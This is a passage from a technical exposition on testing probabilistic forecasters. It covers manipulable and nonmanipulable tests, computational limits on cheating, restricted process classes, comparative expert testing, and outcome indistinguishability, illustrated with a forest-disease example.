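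Fines don't separate honest provers from ignorant ones. Suppose the fine for failing is $100,000 and the test rejects honest provers up to 1% of the time. An honest prover may then need a fee of $1,000 to cover the risk. But an ignorant prover can keep his expected fine barely above $1,000, so any fee that is clearly worthwhile for the honest prover also attracts the ignorant one.

The prover must know the test, or at least the probabilities with which the verifier chooses among several tests. Olszewski and Sandroni show that no single strategy gives him a positive chance of passing all future-independent tests that accept the truth at least half the time. The theorem therefore doesn't apply if the verifier can hide both her test and the probabilities with which she chooses it.

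### Asking about histories that did not occur

A verifier can ask for a complete theory before the first week. For a 20-week season, the theory consists of 1,048,575 forecasts, one for every possible history up to each Monday. Almost all of these histories will never occur, but a test may still use the forecasts for them.

In *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction* (2006), Dekel and Feinberg constructed the first test of this kind that accepts the truth and that an ignorant prover can't be sure to pass. The test assigns each theory a set of histories. If the theory is right, the set is certain to contain the actual history, but it is so small, in a topological sense, that most other theories give it probability zero. For the theory that infections appear independently with probability 30% each week, the set could be all histories in which the share of weeks with infections converges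 to 30%. The construction assumed the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets that the usual axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. Olszewski and Sandroni constructed such a test without this assumption in *A nonmanipulable test* (2009).

The verifier must give up the deadline, since Sandroni's theorem covers complete theories too. A version of Dekel and Feinberg's test can reject a theory after finitely many weeks, but it can never accept one. Foster and Vohra add that an ignorant prover may last an extremely long time before he fails. The test also guarantees only that every cheating strategy fails on some histories, and the forest's actual history may not be one of them.

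### Limiting the prover's computing power

The minimax theorem shows that a cheating strategy exists, but the prover may be unable to compute it. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) describes a test that is quick to run but very hard to cheat. An early version of the paper gives a simple example based on factoring. The verifier reads the zeros and ones of successive weeks as a number m followed by a list of other numbers. She rejects the prover only if the list consists of the prime factors of m and his forecasts, once m was known, gave that list a probability below ε.

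An honest prover rarely fails, because events to which he correctly gives a probability below ε rarely happen. An ignorant prover has to pass for every m, so his forecasts must give the correct factors a probability of at least ε. If ε is 5%, he could find the factors of m with probability 95% by drawing 60 random continuations from his own forecasts. That would be a fast method of factoring, which nobody is known to have.

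A second test treats the outcomes as the transcript of an interactive proof in which only the verifier's messages are random. To pass without knowledge, the forecaster has to predict the prover's messages, so he must be able to solve any problem in PSPACE.

Fortnow and Vohra acknowledge that these results hold only if nature can produce complicated distributions. Infections in a forest are unlikely to encode prime factors, so a test that looks for them would accept almost any forecaster. But the rule for cheating on a calibration test takes hardly any computation.

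### Restricting what the truth may be

The verifier can also refuse to consider some processes. In *Testable forecasts*, Pomatto (2021) describes a test that compares the prover's forecasts with a benchmark and accepts him if they gave the actual history a higher probability than the benchmark did. Without restrictions on the processes, this test is useless, because a prover who knows nothing can almost always pass it. Suppose the benchmark gives each of the 1,024 possible histories of ten weeks the same probability. The prover picks one history at random, declares it impossible and gives each of the other 1,023 a probability of 1/1,023. He beats the benchmark unless the history he ruled out occurs.

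Suppose the verifier knows that infections appear independently each week with the same unknown probability θ, so the prover may announce only a value of θ. Her benchmark averages the probabilities given by all values of θ from 0 to 1, which makes every number of infected weeks out of 100 equally likely. A prover who announces 30% beats this benchmark if between 21 and 39 weeks have infections. If 30% is right, this happens 96% of the time. If he is guessing and every θ is equally likely, he beats it for 19 of the 101 possible numbers, or 19% of the time. No other announcement gives him more than about a 21% chance, and randomizing doesn't help. With 10,000 weeks, this maximum falls to about 3%.

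Pomatto proved that a set of processes is testable exactly when some average of its processes is very far, in total variation distance, from every process in the set. A cheat would naturally forecast with such an average, but the rules exclude it when the set is testable. The processes in which each week's probability depends only on the previous week's outcome form a testable set. A set is not testable if it contains a reference process and every process in the set is close to that one, by a standard measure of how hard processes are to tell apart. So a verifier who already has a good rough model can't use such a test to find an expert to refine it.

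Which probabilities the restriction allows matters as much as how many it rules out. Olszewski and Sandroni note that their theorem still holds if every weekly probability lies between, say, 40% and 60%. It fails if every probability lies outside that range.

Several other restrictions work. In *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (2010), Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues ask the expert to name a date by which he will have learned enough to predict future frequencies sharply. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) covers processes in which the order of the outcomes doesn't affect their probability. Its test uses only the forecasts the expert actually makes.

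All these tests reject an honest prover if the real process is outside the permitted set. If the set is very simple, the verifier may not need the prover. In the example with a constant θ, she could count the infected weeks and estimate θ herself.

### Comparing rival experts

If two provers make forecasts and one of them knows the true probabilities, the verifier can find out which. *Comparative testing of experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) gives a test that does this to any desired accuracy in a fixed time, without restricting the process or asking about histories that did not occur.

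The verifier can compare the probabilities that the two provers gave to what happened. Suppose one prover forecasts a 30% chance of infections each week, the other forecasts 50%, and infections appear in 30 of 100 weeks. The first prover gave this history a probability about 3,700 times as high as the second did. If both make nearly the same forecasts, the verifier may be unable to tell them apart, but it matters less which one she believes.

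A score for a single prover is harder to interpret. If the average squared difference between his forecasts and the outcomes is 0.21, he may be a poor forecaster, or he may be a perfect one and the disease hard to predict. A prover who always says 30% gets this score when infections appear in 30% of weeks. His score can be compared with a rival's for the same weeks.

As in a debate, the verifier has to assume that one of the two experts is informed. Foster and Vohra's survey describes Olszewski and Sandroni's result that several ignorant experts can each pass a test designed to select the expert who knows the truth, without coordinating. Feinberg and Stewart's *Testing Multiple Forecasters* checks whether each expert is calibrated on the weeks when the others made particular forecasts. In a variant of this test, several false experts can't all be sure of passing, even when no true expert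 is present, but some true experts fail.

### Outcome indistinguishability

A verifier can ask whether anyone could tell from the outcomes that the probabilities are false, instead of asking whether they are true. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) developed this idea for predictions about individuals, such as a patient's chance of surviving five years. Each patient either survives or dies, and nobody can repeat the five years.

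For the forest, let p be a program that gives each tree i a probability p(i) of dying within five years. Draw a random tree and record what really happened to it, with o* = 1 if it died. For comparison, make up an outcome õ for the same tree by tossing a coin that comes up 1 with probability p(i). A *distinguisher* A is a program that receives a tree and an outcome and prints 0 or 1. The predictor p is outcome-indistinguishable for a class of distinguishers if, for every A in the class,

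|Pr[A(i, o*) = 1] − Pr[A(i, õ) = 1]| ≤ ε.

Suppose half the trees are oaks, of which 10% die, and half are pines, of which 50% die. A predictor that gives every tree a 30% chance of dying is right on average. But a distinguisher that prints 1 only for dead pines will print 1 for 25% of the real pairs and 15% of the simulated ones, so the predictor fails if ε is 5%. A predictor that gives oaks a 10% chance and pines a 50% chance passes this test.

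Unlike the tests in Sandroni's theorem, a distinguisher doesn't have to accept every honest prover. It might check whether trees on both banks of a river die at the same rate. In some forests they do and in others they don't, so neither answer counts as passing. The predictor only has to produce each answer about as often as the real forest does.

Dwork and colleagues define four levels of access, which give the distinguisher more and more information about the predictor. In the table, s is the size of the distinguishers and d is the number of bits that describe a tree. The sizes leave out constants, including those in the exponents.

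| Level | What the distinguisher can use | Size of a predictor that passes |
|---|---|---|
| No access | The tree and the outcome | s/ε² |
| Sample access | Also the prediction for that tree | s/ε² |
| Oracle access | Also the predictions for q trees of its choice | s·q^(1/ε²) |
| Code access | Also the predictor's program | d^(2^(1/ε²)) |

A predictor that passes exists at every level, however complicated the forest is. To build one, a learning algorithm starts with any predictor, looks for a distinguisher that works, and uses it to correct the predictions. In the example, it would raise the probability for pines. Each correction brings the predictions closer to the real probabilities, so the process ends after about 1/ε² corrections.

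Sample access amounts to requiring calibration within every group of trees that the class of distinguishers can pick out. At this level and the one below it, the predictor stays small, and for ε = 10% the formula gives 100 times the size of a distinguisher. With oracle access, each corrected predictor may have to contain q copies of the previous one. Even for q = 2, the formula then gives about 10^30 times the size of a distinguisher at the same ε.

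This growth is probably unavoidable. A distinguisher with oracle access can use the predictor's answers to easy questions to check its answers to harder ones. For example, counts of groups of four mutual acquaintances in a network help to check counts of groups of five. Simple distinguishers can therefore force the predictor to solve a very hard problem. Dwork and colleagues proved that, under a standard assumption about how hard such counting is, predictors at the upper two levels cannot always be efficient. They conclude that auditors of risk-prediction programs should at least be able to query the program, because this allows stronger tests than past predictions alone.

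A verifier with her own random sample of trees can check a finite class of distinguishers by comparing how often each one prints 1 for real and for simulated outcomes. The number of trees she needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of distinguishers. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) studies how many examples it takes to learn a predictor that passes this kind of check. Checking and learning both need many trees from one population. The forest's weekly record is a single history, so outcome indistinguishability does not apply to it without further assumptions.

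Passing also doesn't make the probabilities true. Suppose half the trees are certain to die and half are certain to live, but nothing in the available data shows which are which. A predictor that assigns 50% to every tree passes, although it is wrong by 50 percentage points for each one. If somebody later invents a sap test that separates the two groups, the predictor fails against a new distinguisher that uses the test.

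### A single event in the past

Suppose tree 300,000 fell across a footpath last June, and the forest's owner says the probability of this was only 1%. The verifier can check several related claims. Records or signed readings may show that the tree fell. If the owner published a commitment to his estimate in May, he can open it to prove that he didn't invent the figure afterwards. But she has to know that he made only one commitment. With 1,024 commitments, he could have covered every combination of outcomes for ten trees and opened only the correct one.

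He can also prove that a particular program outputs 1% when given the inspection records from May. Both are shared input, so an ordinary interactive proof is enough, though she still has to decide whether to trust the program and the records.

Or he can claim that 1% of similar trees fall each year, which she can check by sampling other trees. But the proportion depends on which trees count as similar. Perhaps 1% of all oaks fall, but 8% of oaks older than 150 years, and 30% of old oaks with a fungus at the base. If tree 300,000 was an old oak with the fungus, it belonged to all three groups. Dwork and colleagues point out that a detailed enough description fits only one individual, which leaves no group in which to measure a frequency.

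None of these checks can test the probability for that one tree. Outcomes alone can't even show whether it was strictly between 0 and 1, because the wind and the state of the roots may have made the fall certain.

The fall itself is some evidence against the owner's estimate of 1%, because it was 30 times as likely if the probability was 30%. A verifier who is willing to reject honest estimates 5% of the time may reject his 1%, though she could not have rejected an estimate of 10%. But this reasoning is valid only if she chose the tree before June. If 1% had been right for every tree in the forest, about 10,500 would have fallen, and by picking one of those afterwards she could reject a correct estimate every time.
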